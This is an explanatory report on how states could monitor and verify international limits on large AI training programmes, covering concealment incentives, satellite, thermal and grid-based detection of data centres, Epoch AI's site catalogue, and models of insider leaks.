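# When risky research programmes are too large to hide: the conditions for international monitoring

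## The claim and the ideas it rests on

International monitoring of dangerous research means that states watch one another for work that an agreement forbids or that they fear. Its modern form dates from 1945, and *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) traces it to nuclear weapons. Earlier agreements had mostly limited how armies used particular weapons in war. After 1945, governments also tried to control the spread of a technology in peacetime. Their first attempt, a plan for United Nations control, failed. Test bans and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 followed, then conventions against biological and chemical weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in the early 1960s.

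Controls of this kind have worked better for some technologies than for others, and one likely reason is the size of the research programmes. A few dangerous technologies require programmes so large and expensive that hiding one would take more money and effort than a government would accept. A programme's footprint is the people, money, buildings, power and special parts that it needs and that outsiders may notice. The claim is that states can govern a technology with limited rules, introduced a step at a time, without watching every firm and laboratory in the world. This requires both that the footprint is large and that only a few actors could do the work.

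Trager gives examples of technologies that may need programmes too large to hide and of others that don't. Trager concedes that it may be impossible to stop the spread of simple AI in drones, but swarms of autonomous weapons may take the resources of a larger actor, which would be easier for regulators to monitor. Genetic engineering, by contrast, is coming within reach of smaller actors. Some high schools now teach gene editing, the tools keep getting cheaper, and the capacity to cause a catastrophe is passing from a handful of national leaders to many individuals, whose work satellites are little use in detecting.

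Advanced AI is the main present-day programme to which the claim might apply. Developers train an AI model by running a program over large amounts of data, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does its tasks well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Training runs on AI chips, which are processors that do many of these operations in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A data centre houses the chips and their power and cooling equipment.

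*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) estimates that the computing behind many frontier systems costs around $100 million, while each use of a finished model can cost as little as a few cents. Far more actors can run such a model than can build one. The paper also notes that algorithms and data are relatively easy to copy or steal, while chips are physical objects that come from a narrow supply chain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier development was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

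### Rules that start with a few

Incremental governance means governing a technology through a series of limited rules, usually applied first to the few most capable actors and later widened or tightened. Emery-Xu and colleagues set this approach alongside the alternatives, which makes their article a good guide to what it can and cannot do. They sort the options by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply while actors develop a technology, while it spreads, or once people use it.

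| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | States enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Guardrails on research, as at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA | National verification of technology caps | International verification, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Non-proliferation regime, as for nuclear weapons | International monopoly |
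| Deployment | Soft law, such as professional standards | National standards, such as the OECD privacy principles | International regulation, as at the World Trade Organization |

National standards can start with a few countries. Officials and experts in like-minded states draft rules, each state enforces them at home, and the states gradually bring them into line. A few countries do most AI research, much as a few emit most carbon dioxide, so a handful can begin without waiting for a global treaty. Their rules may become "stepping stones" to a broader regime. Other regimes have also grown from small groups. Dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union eventually produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 190 signatories, and the Financial Action Task Force, a body against money laundering, grew from the G7 to 40 members. The drawback is that countries without the technology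 may have no part in the crucial decisions while the regime takes shape.

A serious objection in the same article is that standards of this sort allow some states to hold out. Whether that matters depends on the stage. If America does not match France's privacy protections, the loss is America's. But if France alone limits the development of a military technology, it gives its rival an advantage and may well drop the limit. States in a race can gain by cutting corners. They also tend to write national security exemptions into their own rules, and secretive defence establishments are hard to hold to any standard. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suspect that national standards may work only when backed by a firmer arrangement, and they compare several candidates.

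They judge the most feasible option to be a non-proliferation regime modelled on the nuclear one, which they call NPT+. A small club keeps the technology, its members accept norms about use, and everyone else is compensated for going without it. Monitoring goods that cross borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country, and violations are easier to attribute when there are few suspects. Trager had already argued for such a club for autonomous weapons, because the powerful rarely accept limits on their own power but will enforce limits on others to protect a privilege. However, if members keep gaining by taking risks against each other, excluding outsiders only reduces the number of actors taking those risks.

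Intrusive verification would also bind the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues are pessimistic about this. They list arms treaties back to 1868 and find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case, because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons as a substitute and it had no verification provisions. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once missile defence began to look workable. This history is a serious warning, but few technologies could have supplied a counterexample, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "intelligent" technology has no precedent.

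Their other alternative is an international monopoly, in which a single body controls the advanced chips or some other essential input. No state could then do large-scale training alone, so inspectors would no longer have to separate each state's permitted training from its forbidden training. But the nearest precedent, the 1946 American Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, failed, and a state that took control of such a body would hold enormous power. A monopoly might also arise without any agreement, if one country or firm got far enough ahead.

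Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose among these arrangements. Trager sees a more urgent need for standing international bodies that watch new technologies and propose responses before each crisis, so that governments do not have to start again every time. Existing staged proposals for AI combine elements of all the arrangements.

### Watching, judging and finding what nobody reported

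Whichever arrangement states choose, someone has to notice large programmes that should not exist and decide what they mean. Monitoring means collecting information about what an actor is doing, with or without its cooperation. Verification means using that information to judge whether the actor is keeping to an agreed rule. For example, photographing a new data centre by satellite is monitoring. Concluding that nobody inside has trained a model above the permitted size is verification, and requires more evidence than the photograph.

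Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can use espionage, or satellites and other remote sensors operated without the observed state's permission ("national technical means" in treaty language), to see the broad shape of that state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply. Neither reliably shows what the observed state's computers are calculating. Harack and colleagues look to cooperative methods for that, in which the observed state helps to demonstrate its own compliance.

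Enforcement is separate from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use. It refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and they decide what to do. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's verification tools as possible models for AI.

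In verification, Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared work from finding undeclared work. Checking declared work means confirming that a developer made its models in the way it reported and that they have the properties the rule requires. Ruling out undeclared work means confirming that the reports leave nothing out, such as unaccounted-for computing time in a known data centre or chips at an undisclosed site. An undeclared programme is work that a rule covers but the actor has not reported, so it can take place inside a building that everybody knows about. Baker and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that a cheat will choose the weakest check, so the chance of catching one is roughly the chance that the weakest check will succeed.

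They consider only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months. To monitor smaller uses, inspectors would have to intrude on ordinary computers, and small violations could be lost in statistical noise.

A large footprint helps mainly in detecting undeclared work, and even a big programme may be spread over many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work together on a single training run. Sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could then take part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on detecting secret data centres. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training can be spread out in this way with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, the total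 stock of chips would be too large to hide, but a single building would not necessarily reveal the programme.

### When hiding pays

"Too large to hide" is loose talk, since a government can hide almost anything if it will pay enough. What matters is whether hiding is worth it. An actor hides a programme only if

B > K + qL

Suppose a state has promised not to train AI models above a certain size but is considering training one in secret. B is its gain from the secret work, such as a lead over rivals that keep the promise, minus the ordinary cost of chips and salaries, which an open programme would also have to pay. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that industry-wide safety rules need verification so that nobody can break them in secret for such a competitive advantage. K is the concealment cost, meaning the extra money, delay and lost efficiency that secrecy imposes, such as the added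 months from working away from the state's best sites. q is the chance that others find the programme in time to act, for instance a 40% chance that a foreign intelligence service spots it before training ends. L is the state's loss if they do, as when suppliers stop selling it chips and rivals drop their own restraint. If discovery also stops the project, L includes the forfeited gain.

As an invented example, let B be 100, K 20 and L 200. Hiding is no longer worthwhile once qL reaches 80, which requires a q of 0.4. If the penalty L falls to 100, observers need a q of 0.8. If L stays at 200 but the burden of concealment K rises to 60, a q of 0.2 is enough. A large footprint tends to raise both K and q, so size can deter hiding even when surveillance is mediocre.

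So detection does not have to be certain. Krass, in a book written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dealt with both the technical side of verification and the political question of how much is enough, given that total certainty is unobtainable. But detection deters nobody if no consequences follow. Ikle (1960) was early to make this point, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and the consequences examined there are a reasonable list of what L can include: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore its position, and measures that go further. *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* (1998), a note from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches the corresponding result with a model in which the cheat's best choice is to cheat a great deal if political sanctions are small and very little if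 they are large.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a more exact relative of the condition. In their model one state may arm and another watches from outside, without inspectors. A deal between them can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

In each period, a secret investment in arms succeeds with probability λ, and outside intelligence detects it with probability τ. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The arming state loses that reward if its arms appear or if it is caught first, and the bracket accounts for both cases. W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once armed, V is what it would receive after the deal collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side corresponds to qL and the right side to B. Their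 k is the cost of arming itself, with no separate term for concealment.

Inspections would raise the chance of detection, but Coe and Vaynman show that they can also make the inspected state less secure, because inspectors who can see whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. On their account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful limits on conventional arms covered only the building of capital ships, the largest warships, which spies could count reliably without inspections. This may be the best argument for the importance of size, since a programme that outsiders can see for themselves raises the chance of detection without inspections.

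The condition cannot change everyone's behaviour. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, supposes that a treaty partner may be a Violator, a Complier or a Deterrable, and that the other side does not know which. The threat of detection determines only the Deterrable's choice. That choice depends on the q the actor believes in, so a government that overrates its own secrecy will start a programme that it should have expected to lose. L poses a harder problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single successful violation could bring so much power that nobody could retaliate afterwards, which is why q counts only discovery in time.

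So far this describes one actor's decision. Each additional capable actor faces the same decision, so a chance of escape that is tolerable with two countries may be intolerable with twenty. Dual-use equipment or research, which serves both permitted and forbidden purposes, gives a secret programme cover and so lowers q and often K. The faster an actor can finish, the lower q is, because others have less chance of finding the work while they can still stop it. Falling costs do the most damage, because a smaller programme is cheaper to hide and harder to find, and more actors can afford to try.

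## Physical traces: buildings, power and heat

Large programmes are hard to hide mainly because some of their inputs have a minimum scale. In frontier AI, chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI trends, describes a standard AI rack as a cabinet slightly over two metres tall that holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Almost all of this power turns into heat, too much for fans and air conditioners to remove, so liquid carries it to cooling machines that must stand outdoors.

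Large sites also need many people. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and a finished site still needs technicians close by. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

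A government can mask some of these traces, but masking each one takes resources and may leave a new trace. A site that generates its own electricity, for example, leaves less in the grid's records but has a power plant beside it. Unusual locations have the same drawbacks. Teague and colleagues found that seabed sites would be very expensive and slow to build, and would need specialised shipyards and ships that outsiders can watch.

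Under the condition B > K + qL, a disguise is worthwhile only if it adds less to K than it takes off qL. Suppose the loss on discovery, L, is 200 and a disguise cuts the chance of discovery, q, from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected loss falls by 40, so the disguise is worthwhile only if its cost and delay add less than 40 to K. If the extra construction gives observers something new to notice and q falls only to 0.4, that limit drops to 20. A bigger programme is more visible and has more to mask, so size tends to raise both q and K.

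### The load of 100,000 chips

The leading data centres of mid-2024 held about 100,000 H100s, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used roughly that much computing capacity to train its Grok 4 model. Each chip draws about 700 watts at full load, and the power needed by the whole site follows in three steps:

100,000 chips × 700 W = 70 MW for the chips alone

70 MW × 1.74 ≈ 122 MW for all the computing equipment

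122 MW × 1.09 to 1.2 ≈ 133 to 146 MW for the whole site

The factor of 1.74 comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology* and covers the ordinary processors, memory, networking and power supplies around the AI chips. Epoch AI derived it from a newer Nvidia server, so it is only approximate for the H100. The last factor accounts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies. For other operators it assumes 1.4, which would bring the site to about 170 MW. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW for a cluster of this size.

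Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses the rule of thumb that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) serves about a million American homes, so the example site's 140 MW would serve about 140,000. Data centres typically average only 60–80% of their capacity, which lowers the figure to between 85,000 and 110,000 homes, still as many as in a sizeable town. Epoch AI also compares a site of just under 50 MW to Albany, the capital of New York State, and the example site needs nearly three times as much power.

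By late 2026 a site like this was small. These were the largest that Epoch AI knew of in late November, with the power of their computing equipment alone:

| Site | Owner | Computing power supply (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, successor to xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, used by OpenAI | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
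| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Epoch AI had catalogued 99 sites by then. Their combined power capacity, including cooling and other overheads, was 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the highest computing capacity every seven months. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computing per watt, so power is an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Abilene, for example, has less power than New Carlisle but more computing capacity.

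### What observers can measure from outside

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), published the year before Epoch AI's first catalogue, lists ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. Five need little or no access from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their own location or forbidden uses. The list was a starting point drawn from precedents in other fields, such as the IAEA's use of satellite images to plan inspections. Wasil and colleagues did not test the methods on AI sites, but researchers have since tested some of the remote methods on real data centres.

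**Optical satellite images**, which record reflected sunlight as ordinary photographs do, have had the most testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features an analyst can identify when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less: a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators, a substation that connects the site to the grid, and cooling equipment. The small fans on some cooling units are clear only in sharper images. A trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue wrote the study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

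These images are most useful during construction, when analysts can watch builders clear the land, lay the foundations, put up the steel frame and roof, and install the cooling. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the racks will be arranged. Afterwards, little is visible from above except the cars in the car park, though a sharp enough image may show cooling fans turning.

The study followed the construction of one site, a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a free satellite image from the previous day supported this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else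 by "steel structures". It also moved the completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026. The analyst could therefore use the images to correct the builder's account, as a verifier would want to do, but already knew where to look. An image from May 2024, before any announcement, shows only two fenced yards and some storage units, which is too little to identify the site as a future data centre.

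The other site, xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, was already finished, and the analyst tried to work out what it contained. The local utility had published the positions and capacities of two substations. The analyst found a third in the images and inferred that its capacity was similar to that of the published 150 MW substation, because the two were about the same size. The utility's later statements roughly confirmed this. xAI also had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and an image from October showed 12. Someone had hired an aeroplane to take the photographs that exposed the violation. A satellite could also have counted the turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but someone would still have had to think of checking.

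Optical images can't show the number or type of chips inside a building, who is using them or what they are calculating. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research AI computing, argued in late 2024 that this limits the images' value for tracking the spread of computing power, and that power consumption is also hard to estimate from them. The later studies have partly answered the objection about power consumption, but not the other objections. Clouds and smoke can also block the view.

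**Thermal images** record heat, so they should be most useful once a site is running. Wasil and colleagues considered them particularly promising because chips give off a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Epoch AI has sometimes used thermal images from drones to judge when a site has started operating. Thermal images from satellites are also becoming more detailed. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish details down to 3.5 metres, enough to separate a hall from its substation. However, many industrial buildings give off heat, and a thermal image doesn't show whether the source is AI chips or other machinery. The Federation of American Scientists left tests of thermal images on data centres to future research, so the case for using them is still mostly theoretical.

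**Radar satellites** send out radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They record the shape of the ground and structures, which makes them best for tracking construction and deliveries, particularly in places too cloudy for optical images. They don't measure heat or computing. The Federation of American Scientists also left testing radar on data centres for later.

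Observers can use **power-grid analysis** to look for data centres that are already running. Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than at night, while a data centre's demand is high and nearly flat. If observers can measure the energy that reaches a site, they can roughly estimate how much computing it could do, though Wasil and colleagues warned that such estimates may only be good enough to catch large violations.

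National electricity totals would help little. Epoch AI estimates that even a planned 3.3 GW site would use only about 0.25% of China's power, so a 150 MW site would use about 0.01%. Observers need records for a particular substation or customer, which they can get only with the utility's cooperation or through a spy. Even then, a flat load does not prove that a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings, telephone exchanges and some factories have the same pattern. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW.

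**Permits and construction records** can reveal a site before building starts. In the United States, the diesel generators that provide backup power normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and capacity of the generators, the address, the owner and the planned buildings. These plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Backup capacity can also be far below the site's full power, increasingly so at the largest sites. The main weakness for international monitoring is that a government with a secret site would not publish its permit.

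### What Epoch AI's catalogue covers

Epoch AI has combined most of these methods in its Frontier Data Centers project, the largest public attempt to find AI sites and measure them from outside. Its researchers start from company announcements, news, social media, other databases and satellite images. After *The New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. Satellite images helped them find sites, but usually after a tip had narrowed the search.

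Three features in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Cooling matters most, since the researchers can use it to estimate power. They identify the type of cooling unit, measure its size, count its fans and work out how much heat it can remove, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

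Computing power supply = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead arises because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

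Most checks have been less exact than that. In principle, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI's power estimates have ranged from 77% to 118% of reference values based on other evidence, such as known numbers of chips. This agreement is weaker support for the model's accuracy because Epoch AI used some of the same evidence to tune it. Overall, Epoch AI judges that an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

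The largest errors come from misreading the equipment. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Nobody designed such buildings to hide anything, but for now they are an exception to the rule that heat leaves visible signs. Epoch AI expects these designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

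Where possible, the researchers compare several estimates. For Stargate Abilene, they had six estimates of each building's power, based on substations, turbines, cooling, chips and company statements. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

In November 2025 the catalogue covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%. The estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. This is impressive progress for a public project with no inspectors or classified satellites.

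The other half need not be hidden. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that began operating before 2024, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of computing. Nor is 46% the chance of catching a cheat, because nearly all the catalogued sites belong to companies that had no reason to hide them and often advertised them. The catalogue shows how well outsiders can measure a large site they have located, but much less about how often they would find one whose owner wanted it kept secret.

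### The United States and China

Most of the sites in the catalogue are American. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Iowa and Nebraska four each. This is partly because companies have built there and partly because outsiders can find more information about American sites. Local governments in the United States post permits online, and companies publish plans and seek investors. Epoch AI has set a lower size requirement for sites abroad to even out its coverage.

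For China, observers have to rely more on images, which still reveal a good deal. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reconstructs the history of a site in Inner Mongolia that Huawei had announced. Land clearing began in October 2023. The researchers inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 because it looked finished and turning cooling fans had left smears of colour in the image. In March 2026 they saw condensed water vapour above the same building and concluded that it was probably still operating. A second building had cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as operational until May. A third followed in August.

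Three buildings gave the site an estimated 170 MW for computing. Epoch AI checked its cooling figures against the rest of the power equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports 286 MW of cooling capacity across four buildings, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. These figures are close enough to establish the site's scale, but not its exact load.

The amount of computing is harder to establish. Epoch AI puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An observer who knew only the two sites' power supply and assumed they used the same chips would misjudge their relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. Epoch AI has to infer the chips from company disclosures and from what Huawei was selling at the time, so its estimate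 depends on market knowledge as well as satellite imagery.

A larger site in the same region is less well documented. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, based on images, the cooling model and knowledge of Chinese chips. It identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. Together the two sites hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the Chinese total if ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is right to put that total at about 2.8 million. The catalogue's timelines for Horinger and Ulanqab show that outsiders can study a Chinese site closely, but two sites are far from a national inventory.

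Secrecy may not be the main obstacle so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large AI computing systems, judged that Chinese owners may have become more secretive but this had not reduced its coverage. Construction on this scale is also easy to see from the ground. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes new transmission lines in Ulanqab, as many as 30,000 workers from across the country, and a building site the size of a small American city, with server racks visible from the road. Al Jazeera's open-source unit followed another campus there by satellite. According to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, the land went from fields and a small village in July 2025 to a working first phase of about 200 MW in roughly 15 months. But these are open projects that China is proud of,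 and a secret programme would presumably try to look different.

### Smaller and disguised sites

A state that wanted to escape detection could use smaller sites, build underground or make a data centre look like some other industrial plant. Teague and colleagues consider underground and disguised sites on land more likely than underwater ones. Each option has costs, as any attempt to mask a large site does, but the costs fall quickly with size. Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most explicit attempt to say where detection gives out. Their judgements, for sites of four sizes, are roughly as follows:

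| H100-equivalents | What shows outside | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Cooling and power equipment on an industrial scale | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but observers can't rule it out |
| 10,000 (about 10 MW) | Large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building | Mostly detectable | Observers can't rule it out |
| 1,000 (about 1 MW) | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder to detect | Detection unlikely |
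| 100 (about 0.1 MW) | Ordinary air conditioning | Physical methods fail | Physical methods fail |

This puts the detection threshold, the smallest programme that observers can expect to find with their existing tools, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide it. A site of that size would fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would have no cooling towers.

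The number of possible sites also grows as the facilities sought get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which Koopmanschap and Barten note is probably an undercount. Even so, a government could examine that many sites one by one. Above 0.1 MW, there were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, hidden among millions of other business customers that use about as much electricity.

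The evidence for the threshold is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes largely from a single program, written by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture, because the program would have to reject an enormous number of other buildings. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. Its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and concludes that analysts may be unable to find even those without prior knowledge of their location.

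The two judgements are compatible if satellites are better at confirming a suspicion than at producing one. Baker and colleagues would also use them this way, taking visible-light and infrared images to identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than any of these studies, since they have sharper satellite images, intercepted communications and informants, but what they can find is secret.

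A violator with a single site of 100,000 chips would face a high K and probably a substantial q, though nobody has measured q for an owner who was trying to hide. Both fall steeply below 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to link sites of 5,000 chips, each of which would be under that threshold.

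## Leaks, false alarms and how evidence adds up

Even a data centre too small to stand out in a satellite image has staff who know what it is for, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people in OpenAI's public list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 in Meta's list for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's list for Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance technicians and suppliers' staff.

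### How often insiders leak

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a large group can keep a secret comes from outside arms control. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing could have lasted. The model needs only the number of insiders, N, and the chance p that any one of them gives the secret away in a given year, deliberately or by accident:

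chance of exposure by year t = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N insiders keep quiet for a year, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one talks. Grimes uses this chance as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks occur at random. The formula then gives the chance of at least one leak by year t.

The formula wrongly caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63%, even if millions of people know, because the bracket can never exceed 1. A direct calculation, 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), has no such cap. The two give similar results for the cases below.

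To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Peter Buxtun revealed the study 25 years after penicillin had made this indefensible. Frederic Whitehurst revealed bad forensic science at the FBI about six years after first warning his superiors. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p. With the NSA's 30,000 staff as N, PRISM gives about 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gives almost the same, but the FBI case gives 245 in a million, 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest figure to avoid overstating the chance of exposure.

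| Insiders | Years | Chance of exposure if p is 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure if p is 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 96.5% | almost 100% |
| 287 (as for GPT-4) | 2 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 1,254 (as for Gemini) | 2 | 1% | 41% |

At the lower value of p, a secret that 1,000 people share will probably last ten years and one that 100,000 share almost certainly won't. This supports the idea that large programmes leak. But the last row is closer to a secret AI project, and whether that secret would last ten years depends almost entirely on which value of p is right.

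Five weeks after the paper, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) amended the formula. The original holds only if the number of insiders stays constant. If people join or leave, the yearly risk has to be integrated over time. With the original formula, the chance that the secret had come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. The conclusions about groups of constant size did not change, but the corrected formula is needed for a programme that is adding staff.

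The estimate of p is a more serious problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the true p could be far lower. Hagen also objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. Counting people who didn't know makes the estimate of p too low. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person who knew was about 30 times Grimes's figure. Grimes acknowledges both problems and expects most conspiracies to have a higher p than the one in the model. Grimes may be right, but three cases are too few to show it, especially when the highest estimate is 60 times the lowest.

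Grimes also assumes that insiders leak independently, each with the same fixed probability. In reality they share an employer, a government and a level of fear. Suppose that half of all secret programmes control their staff so well that nobody ever leaks, while in the other half p is twice Grimes's figure. The average p is unchanged, but the chance of exposing a programme of 100,000 people within ten years falls from 96.5% to about 50%, because extra staff add no risk where nobody leaks. A government that is confident its programme belongs to the first half will not worry much about the average risk.

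Finally, public exposure is different from discovery by an intelligence service. Hagen shows that one leak often isn't enough to end a secret, contrary to what Grimes assumes. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Little happened, and Hagen thinks this was because only Snowden brought proof. A group that included a Public Health Service employee sent an editorial about Tuskegee to two national newspapers, also without result.

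A foreign intelligence service might have taken such reports more seriously. It can compare a tip with satellite images and intercepted messages, and it doesn't need to convince newspaper readers. It can also recruit informants, which Grimes leaves out by counting only leaks from within. So q, the chance that others discover a programme in time to act, could be well above the chance of a public scandal. But a service that relies on one engineer for its information may be unable to prove it to other governments without identifying the engineer.

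### Giving staff a way to talk

States that agree to limit AI could make leaks more likely. Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, alongside ordinary national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart judge that states could set up the programmes and interviews within a year, whereas most technical verification methods need years of research first.

Letting employees speak without their government finding out is hard. Encrypted messages do little to protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the agreement require each government to send relevant employees, at regular intervals, to a nearby building that the verifier controls. If every visit is the same length, nobody outside can tell who has talked.

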